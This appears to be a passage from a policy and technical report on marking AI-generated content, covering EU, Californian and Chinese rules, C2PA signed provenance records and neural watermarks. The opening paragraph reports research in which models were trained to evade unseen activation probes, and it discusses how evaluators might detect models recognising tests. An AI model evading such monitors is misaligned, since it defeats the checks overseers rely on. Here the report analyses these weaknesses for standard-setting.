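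Evaluators with access to a model's activations could still misinterpret them. A probe is a small program that looks for a particular pattern in the activations, and it may react to the style of a test rather than to the model's belief that it is being tested. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of December 2025* also reports that researchers trained models to evade, when prompted, probes the models had never seen. Because the researchers trained the models to do this, the result doesn't show that ordinary models evade probes. But a standard should treat a probe that finds nothing as only weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised the test. It should also require the laboratory to inhibit the suspected pattern and report whether the model's behaviour changes. As a control, the laboratory should inhibit an unrelated pattern by the same amount.

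## Deciding what to mark and with which technique

Marks on AI-generated content have to work in uncontrolled settings. For example, a stranger may check a picture years after it was made, using a copy that has passed through several websites. Before choosing a marking technique, a standards body therefore has to decide what someone checking the content should be able to find out.

Someone looking at a picture might ask whether a particular AI system made it, a camera took it, anyone has edited it, or a certain newsroom published it. An AI system can add a watermark to the pictures it makes, and the watermark stays in a picture when people copy it. Engineers design watermarks to survive editing, so they are a poor way to detect edits. A digital signature is much better, since the check fails if even one signed pixel has changed. To show that a camera took a picture, the camera has to sign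 it at the moment of capture, because anybody can add a claim about a camera later. A newsroom can sign what it publishes, or keep a database of its pictures to compare with copies.

None of these techniques shows whether a picture is truthful, because a camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene and an AI system can draw an accurate map.

### Five ways to record an origin

*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4, 2024) was an early attempt by NIST to sort the techniques. It separates provenance data tracking from synthetic content detection. Tracking records a file's origin in watermarks or metadata (data stored with a file that describe it). Detection looks for those records or for traces that AI generation leaves behind. The document is an overview and contains no requirements. It also groups watermarks with metadata, although they fail in different ways.

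Standards writers may find it more useful to sort the techniques by where the information is stored, because this largely determines what can destroy it. A provenance record is signed data attached to the file. A watermark is part of the picture, sound or text itself. Fingerprints and generation logs are kept in a database and leave the content unchanged. A fingerprint is a compact description that should still match after light editing, while a log stores the output word for word. A visible label appears on the content, where people can see it without software.

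| Technique | What it can show | What destroys it | Who can check it | What a standard can fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Who signed the file, what they stated about its origin, and whether it has changed since | Stripping the metadata; taking a screenshot | Anyone with suitable software and a list of trusted signers | File format, signature method, required statements |
| Watermark | That the content carries a particular system's signal | Heavy editing; regeneration by another model; deliberate removal | Usually only people with access to the matching detector | Edits it must survive, permitted error rates, how to find the right detector |
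| Fingerprint | That the content closely resembles an item in a database | Editing beyond the matching limit; loss of the database | The database's owner and anyone the owner admits | Method of calculation, matching limit, form of the query |
| Generation log | That a system produced this output | Deletion of the log; rewording of the text | The company that runs the system | What the log holds, for how long, and who may search it |
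| Visible label | What the publisher states about the content | Cropping or painting over | Anyone who can see or hear it | Wording, size, position, duration |

Provenance records and visible labels are the easiest to standardise, because an inspector can read the file or measure the label. A watermark standard also has to specify a test, including how heavily the content is edited and how many errors are acceptable. Outsiders have to trust the company's answer when it comes from logs or a private fingerprint database. A log of everything that people generate is also a serious privacy risk.

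### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act puts the duty to mark on providers, meaning organisations that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how authorities should apply the article, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A provider can work through the duty in four steps:

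1. Check the type of output. The duty covers audio, images, video and text, including content that mixes human and AI work. It leaves out source code, single words, image captions and messages that only machines read.
2. Check the exemptions. The provider need not mark the output if the system only assists with standard editing, does not substantially alter what the user put in, or has legal authorisation for fighting crime.
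3. Mark the output in a form that software can read, and give people a way to detect the mark. Doing only one of these is not enough.
4. Make sure that the marks and detectors together are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible.

The editing exemption depends on whether a change affects the content's meaning, style or intent. An AI translation needs no mark, for example, but an AI summary does. For photographs, exempt edits include removing dust spots and red-eye, minor cropping and blurring faces. Removing or inserting a person requires a mark if it changes the meaning.

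Some edits are hard to classify. The European Commission lists deleting the background as a minor edit, but the background may be the most important part of a news photograph.

The four qualities in the last step also leave room for disagreement, because the guidelines give no error rate for any of them. A solution is reliable if it distinguishes the system's output from other content under normal conditions, and robust if it still does so after common edits and deliberate attacks. It is interoperable if it works across different companies' systems, and effective if people can use it to recognise AI content.

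A provider does not have to use experimental techniques. It also cannot claim that an available technique is infeasible just because its own staff lack the skill, since feasibility does not depend on one company's resources. Implementation cost is a separate consideration that can justify weaker marking in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output cannot leave the car.

The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2, 2026, to comply. Content already available before August 2 needs no mark, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, so many older AI pictures can legally stay unmarked.

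Article 50(4) also requires deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work, to visibly label deepfakes. Deepfakes are AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Websites that only pass on other people's content have no duty under the article, although the Commission encourages them to preserve the marks.

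### Why the Code of Practice requires two layers

On June 10, 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code that turns these duties into commitments, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). It is separate from the code for general-purpose AI, which covers evaluations. The transparency code is based on the premise that no single technique yet meets all four requirements for most content, especially content that can spread online. Signatories therefore commit to marking images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs in at least two layers.

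One layer is signed metadata stating whether the content is AI-generated or altered. The Code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, notes that only C2PA's technology fits this description. The other is an imperceptible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens needs neither.

Using both metadata and a watermark helps because they fail in different circumstances. Suppose 1,000 copies of a picture circulate online. Websites strip the metadata from 700, and heavy editing destroys the watermark in 100. If these losses are independent, about 70 copies end up with no mark, compared with 700 with metadata alone and 100 with a watermark alone.

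The gain may be smaller in practice. If all 100 heavily edited copies had also lost their metadata, using metadata alongside the watermark would not have helped identify any of them. The 300 surviving metadata records would still be useful because they can hold details that do not fit in a watermark. A laboratory should test both layers on the same copies, since multiplying their separate failure rates can overstate how well they work together.

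Bontcheva and colleagues treat fingerprints and logs as optional measures that cannot satisfy the law by themselves. A company that uses them must limit them to the system's outputs and give users control over what it stores. The Code does not require companies to log prompts.

Signatories also commit to keeping any metadata they recognise on files that users put into their systems, and to prohibiting users from deliberately removing it. The Code encourages but does not require them to record the company, the system, the time and the kind of edit. A picture can therefore meet the Code's minimum with a mark that shows only that AI was involved.

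The Code's main weakness is that it sets no threshold for passing. It lists edits that marks should survive, including compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing followed by scanning, but it doesn't specify how strong the edits are or how many marks may fail. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies can test against their own, subject to review by the authorities. A company could therefore comply by passing a test that a competitor would consider too easy.

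By November 18, 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council. The published list does not include xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

Companies that don't sign the Code still have to obey the law. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign have to convince the authorities that their own methods are good enough, and may face more requests for information. This gives companies an incentive to sign, although signing does not conclusively prove that their marks comply.

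### The rules in California and China

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. This avoids the medium that is hardest to watermark, though it also leaves AI-written articles and reviews unmarked. Companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users in total must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated content and let users add a visible one.

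As far as feasible, the hidden disclosure must give the company's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier, or link to a page with this information. California thus requires details that the EU Code only encourages. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to August 2, 2026, the same as the EU's. It also added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for camera makers from 2028.

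China's labelling measures took effect on September 1, 2025, together with a compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025. The measures cover text as well as pictures and sound. Services must add a visible label to content that might mislead the public and a hidden label to the file's metadata. They may also add a watermark.

GB 45438-2025 sets unusually specific requirements for labels. The text of a visible label on an image must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side in height, and a label on a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds. The hidden label uses a metadata field called "AIGC", which holds the content's AI status, the service's name or code, and a reference number. Platforms must check for this field and tell viewers what they find.

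China's rules are the easiest of the three sets to check, because an inspector mostly needs to measure the visible label and read the file's metadata. But a user can easily crop out the label and delete the metadata field, or add the same field to a genuine photograph. The EU's combination of a signature and a watermark is harder to remove or forge, but it is also harder to test.

### One edited photograph under three sets of rules

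Suppose a newspaper photographer photographs a street protest with a camera that signs its files. An editor then opens the picture in a popular AI editing tool made by a company that has signed the EU Code. A light edit might remove dust spots and blur a bystander's face. A heavy edit might remove a police officer who was standing between the protesters and a shop, which changes what appears to be happening.

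In the EU, the light edit needs no AI mark. Minor edits do not normally create a deepfake either. According to the European Outdoor Group, a trade association that summarised the final guidelines, an AI edit becomes relevant when it affects how authentic or truthful the content seems.

For the heavy edit, the toolmaker has to add signed metadata and a watermark, and the newspaper has to publish the picture with a visible label, such as the EU's "AI modified" icon. The newspaper cannot avoid the label by having an editor review the picture, because the exemption for editorial control applies only to text.

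California's Act requires the toolmaker to offer a visible label for images that its system "created or altered", but to add a hidden disclosure only to AI-generated images that the system "created". It is unclear whether a real photograph with one person removed counts as "created", so a cautious company would mark it. The Act doesn't require the newspaper to label the picture.

In China, the heavy edit requires both labels. On a photograph of 6,000 by 4,000 pixels, the visible lettering must be at least 200 pixels high. The newspaper must also declare the AI content if it posts the picture on a platform. Unlike the EU's rules, the Chinese measures do not list exempt edits, so it is less certain whether the light edit needs labels.

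| Rules | Light edit | Heavy edit: toolmaker | Heavy edit: newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No AI mark or label | Signed metadata and watermark | Visible label |
| California | Toolmaker offers a visible label | Offers a visible label; hidden disclosure advisable | No duty under the Act |
| China | Uncertain | Visible and hidden labels | Declaration when posting on a platform |

A newspaper with readers in all three places could still mislead people if it applied every mark. Someone who finds only the AI watermark might conclude that the whole protest was invented. A provenance record could show that a camera captured the scene and that an editor later removed a person. For news photographs, the description of the edit is therefore probably the most valuable part of the record, and the EU should consider making it compulsory.

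### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. The developer then cannot control whether the output carries a mark.

Many image generators add the watermark in a separate step after the model has produced the picture. The original 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, worked this way, and users could turn the watermark off by removing a line of code. Signed metadata is also hard to secure when users run the model themselves. The program needs a secret key to sign its output, but if the developer supplies its own key with the model, every user can sign anything in the developer's name. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore relax the rule on protecting keys when a system runs locally. Logs and fingerprints do not help either, because the output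 never reaches the developer's servers.

A more durable method is to train the model so that everything it produces carries the watermark. This leaves no separate step to delete, but a user can still remove the watermark by training the model further or replacing the part that creates it. Removal then takes more skill and computing power than deleting a line of code, so this method will probably stop casual users but not determined ones.

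The law also leaves a gap in its coverage of open-source models. Open-source AI systems have to comply with Article 50, but a model published by itself is not a system, so the European Commission only encourages its developer to add marks. A company that builds an app on the model becomes a provider and has to mark the app's output. A newspaper that builds its own editing tool from the model has the duties of both a provider and a deployer. But someone who downloads the model and runs it for private purposes has no duty to mark or label anything.

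Developers of open-weight models may sign the Code voluntarily. It encourages them to build a watermark into the model and to provide a detector before release. Companies' terms of use or documentation must normally prohibit users from removing metadata, but for open-source models, companies only need to advise against it. Signatories also promise not to offer tools for getting around the marks.

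A standard could reasonably require marking to be on by default and the watermark to be part of the model itself. It could also specify a removal test, in which a laboratory trains the model further for a fixed number of hours on stated hardware and reports how many outputs still carry a detectable mark. Buyers and regulators could use the results to compare how hard different models' marks are to remove, though the test would not show that a mark is permanent.

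California tries to control distribution instead. From 2027, its amended Act prohibits hosting sites from knowingly offering generative AI systems that lack the required disclosures. A company that licenses its system must also revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a customer has disabled the hidden disclosure. These rules make unmarked systems harder to find, but they have no effect on copies that people have already downloaded.

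Some generators add no mark, so it is risky to treat a missing mark as a sign of human work. Suppose a website receives 1,000 pictures, of which 400 are AI-generated, and 360 of those 400 carry a detectable mark. Of the 640 pictures without one, 40 are AI-generated, or about 6%. Those 40 are likely to include a disproportionate share of the deceptive pictures, because people who want to deceive have the most reason to use a model that adds no mark.

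## Signed provenance records

A viewer can only guess where a picture with no mark came from. With a signed provenance record, software can check whether a file is exactly the one the signer described, down to a single pixel. This precision also makes records fragile, because ordinary resizing and recompression change the file. C2PA's Content Credentials are the main system of this kind. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft add them to AI-generated content, according to IPTC (2026).

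### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a number that software calculates from a file's data by a fixed procedure. SHA-256, one of the hash algorithms in the C2PA standard, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Even a tiny change to the file produces an unrelated hash. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop at the end it begins ef537f25. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so nobody can realistically make a second file with the same hash as the first.

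A hash alone can't stop a forger, because the forger can alter the picture and calculate a new hash. A digital signature prevents this by using a pair of linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software uses the private key to calculate a signature for a particular hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash, but only the holder of the private key can sign a new hash.

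The reader still needs to know whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named holder. A certificate authority, a company that checks applicants, issues the certificate, and a higher authority may vouch for that company. The reader's software follows this chain to check whether it leads to an authority on its trust list. Web browsers use the same type of certificate, called X.509, to check that they have reached a bank's real website.

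### From a prompt to a signed picture

Suppose a designer at a charity asks a commercial image generator for a picture of a flooded railway station. The generator makes a JPEG file and then builds a record in four steps:

1. It writes the assertions, which are individual statements about the file. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds, two of which are compulsory. One gives the actions that took place, in this case "created", with the source type "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", the code for AI-generated content. The other contains a hash of the file.
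2. It makes the claim, a list of the assertions with a hash of each.
3. It signs the claim with the company's private key and adds the company's certificate.
4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and puts the manifest inside the JPEG file.

A single signature protects the claim, the assertions and the picture. It signs the claim, which contains hashes of the assertions, and one of those assertions contains a hash of the picture.

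However, the signer doesn't necessarily vouch for every statement. The claim has separate lists for "created" assertions, which C2PA attributes to the signer, and "gathered" ones, which it does not. If the designer types in a place name and the generator lists it as gathered, the company has not confirmed the location. Software that shows both lists together would give the place name undue authority.

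The manifest sits inside the file it describes, so the generator has to leave the manifest's own bytes out of the hash. C2PA also lets tools leave out older metadata types, such as a caption stored elsewhere in the file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises this as "weak file integrity" and argues that a validator, the software that checks a record, should detect a change to any part of the file. If the generator left such a caption out of the hash, someone could change it from "AI illustration" to "Taken on Tuesday morning" and the file would still pass. The validator would note that the hash had extra gaps, but few readers would understand the note. Putting the caption inside the signed record avoids the problem.

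Certificates also expire, so the generator can get a signed time-stamp from an independent service to prove that the signature existed while the certificate was still valid. With a time-stamp, the record can remain valid indefinitely. A camera that is offline can sign first and get the time-stamp later, as long as it does so before its certificate expires.

### An edit adds a second record

The designer now opens the picture in an editing program that supports Content Credentials, brightens it and adds the charity's logo. The program first checks the generator's manifest against the picture and saves the result. When the designer exports the file, the program writes a second manifest with its own actions, a hash of the new file and its own signature. The exported file contains both manifests. The newer one is the "active manifest", the only one whose hash a reader can compare with the picture.

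C2PA calls the earlier material "ingredients". The original picture is the parent of the new one, and the logo is a component. The designer's prompt could also appear in the first manifest as an input.

An edited file contains the original picture's manifest but normally not its pixels, so a reader can't check the original again. The reader has only the generator's signed description of the original and the editing program's signed statement that the description matched the picture when the program opened them. The reliability of the history therefore depends on the programs that wrote it.

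The list of actions can also have gaps. If the designer crops the picture in a program that ignores Content Credentials and then returns to one that supports them, the list won't include the crop. C2PA treats the next signer as implicitly vouching for it. This is convenient for people who use a mixture of programs, but lenient, since the signing program may have no information about what happened in between.

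### What the reader's software reports

A validator works through the signing steps in reverse, checking the signature on the claim, the certificate and its dates, the hash of each assertion, and finally the hash of the picture. C2PA grades the manifest separately from the picture, which must pass its own check. A manifest is well-formed if it follows the format, valid if the signature also holds, and trusted if the signer's certificate also leads back to a trust list.

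The table gives the main result for the charity's picture in six situations. The codes are those of version 2.3 of the specification.

| What happened | Main code | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed anything | assertion.dataHash.match and signingCredential.trusted | A listed signer described exactly this file |
| Someone changed one pixel | assertion.dataHash.mismatch | This is not the file that the signer described |
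| Someone changed a statement in the record | assertion.hashedURI.mismatch | The statement differs from the one in the signed claim |
| Someone stripped the record | None, because there is no manifest to check | Nothing about the origin |
| The signer is not on the trust list | signingCredential.untrusted | The file and record are intact, but nobody on the list vouches for the signer |
| The authority had withdrawn the certificate before the signing | signingCredential.ocsp.revoked | The manifest is not valid |

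If one pixel changes, the signature still passes because the claim hasn't changed, but the comparison with the picture fails. The mismatch doesn't show which pixel changed or whether the change matters, so a website's recompression of the file produces the same error as a forger's removal of a person from the picture.

The word "valid" is likely to mislead people. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes a "valid" result as meaning that nobody has tampered with the file or the record, but that the signer may not be on the trust list. Anyone can set up a certificate authority on a home computer and issue a certificate in any name, so a hoaxer could strip the records from the flood picture, write and sign a new one that calls it a camera photograph, and get a "valid" result. Software for the general public should show such a result as "unknown signer". The hoaxer may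 not need a certificate at all, because *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out that people can paste the Content Credentials icon onto a picture.

A signer missing from the list may also be honest. C2PA's own list covers authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software makers in its conformance programme. It replaced an interim list, which was to stop accepting new entries on January 1, 2026, under the plan Quinn (2025) presented. Validators can also let users add other lists or trust an individual signer they know.

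### Finding a lost record

The hash is a hard binding because it ties the record to one exact file. A soft binding is a looser link that can survive changes to the file. It is either a watermark that contains an identifier or a fingerprint of the picture.

Suppose the charity stored a copy of its record in an online database, which C2PA calls a manifest repository. A supporter then takes a screenshot of the picture, and the screenshot doesn't include the record. Software can read the identifier from the watermark in the screenshot, send it to the repository and get the record back. C2PA calls a record that people can recover this way a "durable" Content Credential.

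The recovered record is weaker evidence than an embedded one. Its hash can't match the screenshot, which is a different file, so the reader knows only that the record belongs to a picture the screenshot probably came from. If someone had painted a body into the floodwater, the watermark might well survive and lead to the same record. IPTC therefore recommends storing a small copy of the original picture for comparison.

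Fingerprints can also match the wrong picture. If a repository holds 100 million pictures and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being falsely matched in a search, about one search in ten would return at least one wrong record. C2PA recommends that a person review fingerprint matches, which is sensible but impractical for a platform that receives millions of uploads a day.

Finding the right repository is also difficult. According to IPTC, the specification requires validators to query every watermarking system on C2PA's register. One proposal is to add a second, openly readable watermark that indicates which company's system to query, but C2PA has so far included this only in its guidance. Queries also pose privacy risks. Some services need only the identifier, but others need the picture itself, so a journalist checking a leaked photograph might have to send it to an unfamiliar service.

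### Versions and ISO drafts

In July 2026, C2PA listed 2.4 as the current version of its specification. Version 2.0, from January 2024, limited signing to hardware and software and removed named people from the core format. In September 2024, version 2.1 fixed the publicly known security flaws. Version 2.3, from December 2025, added support for live video and plain text files.

Frequent releases fix problems quickly, but they also make it harder for products to work together. A validator needs to support only one version, and it may ignore parts of a record it doesn't recognise. Two validators can therefore both follow the specification and show different histories for the same picture.

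ISO 22144, the version of Content Credentials that ISO is preparing, should give buyers and regulators a more stable text to cite. ISO has assigned it to TC 171/SC 2, a committee on document formats. It is moving slowly for a fast-track project. In September 2026, the catalogue of DIN, the German standards body, still listed only the January 2025 draft. *Content provenance and authentication for trusted content with C2PA* (Hoffmann, Arcidiacono and colleagues, 2025) gives 2025 or 2026 as the expected date of approval.

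The draft probably corresponds roughly to version 2.1, because C2PA's notes for that version mention edits to prepare the text for ISO. If so, C2PA has released three newer versions. Other work already depends on the ISO text, including ISO 32008, an extension for PDF files. According to ISO, that extension finished a round of committee comments in August 2025.

JPEG Trust (ISO/IEC 21617) uses the same kind of record. By design, C2PA reports only whether a record is intact and who signed it. JPEG Trust's profiles also let users add their own rules, such as rejecting any picture with the source type "trainedAlgorithmicMedia".

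Voting on a revised draft of JPEG Trust's first part closed on December 30, 2025, according to ISO. The draft has an annex on how the standard relates to Content Credentials. This should help programmers, who otherwise have to work out which differences between the two closely related formats matter.

### How often records reach the viewer

A provenance record is useful only if it is still there when someone checks for it. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that a monitor checking images from the web had found a C2PA manifest in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) by July 2026. The share was 0.09% in May, but with so few cases the rise could easily be due to chance.

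AI-generated pictures do better, but a March 2026 test still found large gaps in labeling. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI content.

| Platform | Share labelled as AI |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
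| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

These rates measure labelling, not removal. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that many labels were missing because the platform looked for the wrong kind of metadata. Google and OpenAI put the AI statement in a C2PA manifest, while Meta put it in an ordinary, unsigned metadata field. LinkedIn read the manifests but not the ordinary field, so it labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Instagram appeared to do the reverse. Pinterest checked both, but it could interpret OpenAI's manifests and not Google's more complex ones.

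Developers could fix much of this quickly by writing the statement in both places, as IPTC recommends, but this would not help on sites that delete all metadata. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and "most upload paths" strip the records, but gives no rates for individual platforms. A laboratory could run a cheap standard test by uploading 100 signed files to each site, downloading them again and counting the surviving records.

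Platforms usually resize pictures for different screens, and a resized picture with its old record fails the hash check. To keep the history intact, the platform has to check the original, then add and sign a new manifest that lists the resizing. This takes engineering work, and viewers get most of the benefit.

A platform can support the standard and still prevent independent checks, as LinkedIn does. It displays an icon on pictures with valid records and lets users see who signed them. But according to IPTC, the copy it displays no longer contains the record, so a viewer who downloads the picture can't verify it and has to trust LinkedIn.

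### False statements and the Nikon case

A valid signature from a trusted signer shows which product signed the file and that nobody has changed the protected parts since. It does not show that the record's statements were true when signed. A camera can correctly sign a genuine photograph of a screen that displays an AI-generated picture. An editing program can open an AI-generated picture and export it with a record that omits the source type.

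A second mark can expose some of these cases, such as when the record describes a camera photograph but the picture contains an AI generator's watermark. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends reviewing content when the two disagree. However, validators and watermark detectors are usually separate tools, so a reader who runs only one won't notice the conflict.

People may also believe a signed picture more than they should. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026), each participant judged six previews of news articles, with or without a provenance label. The labels made the images seem more credible and increased trust in the news source. This helps honest publishers, but a dishonest publisher with a proper certificate could presumably benefit too, because the label shows where a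 picture came from and not whether the article describes it correctly.

*Content Credentials*, an encyclopedia article, describes a 2025 flaw in the software of Nikon's Z6 III camera. It let someone combine an image of unknown origin with an authentic photograph and get a result with a valid signature. The camera signed the combined picture, so the forger did not have to break any cryptography or steal a key. Nikon revoked the certificates.

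Revoking a certificate does not separate forged pictures from genuine ones. The validator checks whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing, so any picture time-stamped before the revocation can still pass, including forgeries made using the flaw. If the authority backdated the revocation, those forgeries would fail, but so would genuine photographs from the same period.

A validator may not detect the revocation. C2PA's rules let it skip the online check, and if it tries the check but the server doesn't respond, it records that in the results and continues. A court or a newsroom should require a completed check. The lenient rule is probably right for ordinary browsing, because a strict one would make every signed picture fail whenever the authority's server was down.

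C2PA now tries to make such failures less likely by having certificate authorities record in each certificate how well the product protects its signing key and the data it signs. A higher level of protection should make a record more credible, but it can't rule out another flaw like Nikon's, which came from an ordinary camera function.

### Records that expose their makers

A detailed record can endanger the person who took the photo or video. C2PA's example manifest for a photograph includes the camera's GPS location, and one of its use cases involves a person filming police violence at a protest. If that person posts the video with its record intact, the police may learn where and when it was filmed. The human rights organisation WITNESS has also argued that provenance records can expose the people who create the media.

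C2PA makes identity optional. The signature belongs to the camera or program, and the core specification does not require the user's name. *Identity Assertion*, an extension to the standard from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), lets people and organisations who want to be named add a separate identity assertion with a second certificate. A record without a name can still identify someone indirectly. If a camera has its own certificate, for instance, anyone who links one of its pictures to the owner can link all the others.

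The second answer is redaction, in which a later program deletes an assertion, such as the location, and lists the deletion in its own claim. The original signature remains valid because it covers the assertion's hash, not its text. C2PA does not allow anyone to redact the list of actions or the hash of the file, so an editor can't use redaction to hide that AI made a picture.

Redacted text can sometimes be recovered, because its hash remains. Someone could guess likely locations and calculate the hash of each until one matched. A tool can prevent this by mixing random data into the assertion before calculating the hash.

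The larger problem is that many tools do not yet support redaction properly. IPTC therefore advises news publishers to remove every existing manifest before publication and sign a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for. A witness can then prove their identity privately to a newspaper, which publishes the file under its own signature. This protects sources better than redaction by an unreliable program, but it discards the camera's signature, so readers have to trust the newspaper about everything that happened to the file before the newspaper signed it. The newspaper should keep the original file in case a court or an outside investigator needs it.

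### What a missing record means

The validator returns the same result for any picture without a record, whether the camera never made one, a website stripped it, a screenshot left it out, a newspaper removed it to protect someone, or someone removed it to deceive.

A missing record is therefore not evidence that a picture is AI-generated. At present it may even be slight evidence against it, because the biggest AI companies sign their pictures and most cameras don't. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 pictures are AI-generated. Half of these keep their records, but only 0.2% of the other 8,000 have one. That leaves 8,984 pictures without a record, of which 1,000, or 11%, are AI-generated, compared with 20% of the whole collection. If websites stripped every record, the share would return to 20%, and a missing record would not be evidence either way.

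The organisations behind the standard give mixed advice. C2PA's explainer rejects a two-tier system in which people trust all unsigned content less, but its deployment guidance advises readers to treat content without a valid record "cautiously". IPTC hopes that a missing record will one day be enough to signal that content might not be trustworthy. Treating a missing record this way would be unfair to people with older phones and to witnesses who remove records for their own safety, and it would reward anyone who could get a certificate for a false picture.

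A missing record is a good reason to question a file when the supposed source always signs its content and the file came directly from that source. For example, France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast, so an unsigned copy of the full programme on its own website would raise questions. An unsigned clip of the broadcast on social media would not, because the platform may have stripped the record.

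## Watermarks in images, audio and video

A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels themselves, so it can survive an upload that strips the signed record. Unlike a signature check, watermark detection is a matter of degree. The detector measures how strongly a file resembles a marked one, and somebody has to decide how strong the resemblance must be for the file to count as marked.

### How the encoder and decoder work

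Most recent watermarks come from two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder, which engineers train together. The encoder takes a picture and a payload, a short string of bits such as an identification number, and produces an almost identical picture. The decoder takes any picture and returns a score for the presence of the mark, the bits of the payload, or both. Each round of training has four steps:

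1. The encoder marks a picture.
2. Software damages the marked picture at random, for instance by compressing or cropping it, and does the same to an unmarked one.
3. The decoder judges whether each picture has a mark.
4. The training process adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's errors, while keeping the marked picture close to the original.

Google DeepMind trained SynthID for images in this way. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, write the goal as

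minimise E[ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, f is the encoder, g is the decoder and τ is a random change. ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Its first use penalises missed marks and its second penalises false positives. E is the average over pictures and changes, and the visible difference d must stay below a limit ε. The networks learn a pattern that survives the damage in step 2, so a mark may fail against an edit that its developers left out of that step.

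SynthID's pattern depends on the image, which makes it harder to copy onto a different image. The decoder checks for the watermark separately from reading the data it carries, so it can still recognise a badly damaged image as watermarked when it can no longer read the data.

AudioSeal, an open audio watermark with a 16-bit payload, works on the same principle. Its training uses a model of hearing so that louder sounds mask the signal. The detector checks each moment of a recording separately, so it can in principle find a watermarked sentence inside a genuine interview. For video, a common method is to watermark the frames and average the decoder's output over the whole clip.

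### Marking during or after generation

SynthID for images adds the mark after a model has finished the picture. Other methods add it during generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. Tree-Ring hides a pattern in that noise, and its detector runs the process backwards to check for the pattern. Stable Signature retrains the last part of the generator so that every picture it produces is marked.

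Google chose to watermark images after they are generated, mainly because one encoder and one decoder can then serve all its present and future models. This method slightly changes every image. Marking during generation can avoid any loss of quality, but it may make a model's images less varied, which is very difficult to test. Checking for a mark by running a diffusion model backwards is also slow, and Google expects to check images far more often than it marks them.

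A company with many models has good reason to add watermarks after content is generated. But watermarks built into the generation process resist some kinds of deliberate removal much better, so a standard should not require either method.

### Visibility, payload and robustness

A stronger pattern survives more damage but is easier to see. A longer payload carries more information but leaves less of the pattern for each bit. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) measured this on 85 pictures with PixelSeal, an open watermark with a 256-bit payload. The table shows the results after JPEG compression at quality 75, a common setting on sharing sites. FLIP estimates the difference a viewer would notice when switching between the original and the marked picture.

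| Strength of the mark | Visible difference (FLIP) | Bits read correctly | Pictures with all 256 bits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 90.7% | 2% |
| 0.15 | 0.024 | 98.8% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 0.030 | 99.8% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 0.051 | 99.9% | 87% |

ChunkySeal carries 1,024 bits, and after the same compression its decoder recovered the whole payload from fewer than 4% of pictures.

A checker who already knows which payload to expect does not need every bit. If the bits read from an unmarked picture behave like fair coin flips, the chance that at least k of n match the expected payload is

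P(k, n) = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed over i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. With 256 bits, 167 matches are enough to bring this below one in a million. All 85 pictures passed this test at strength 0.15, though only 27 of them gave the full payload. With AudioSeal's 16 bits, even a perfect match happens by chance once in 65,536 tries, so a short payload cannot provide such strong evidence.

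A checker who doesn't already know the payload needs error correction. TrustMark, another open image watermark, uses 35 of its 100 bits for error correction and 4 for a version number. At the default strength, the other 61 bits were read correctly in every picture.

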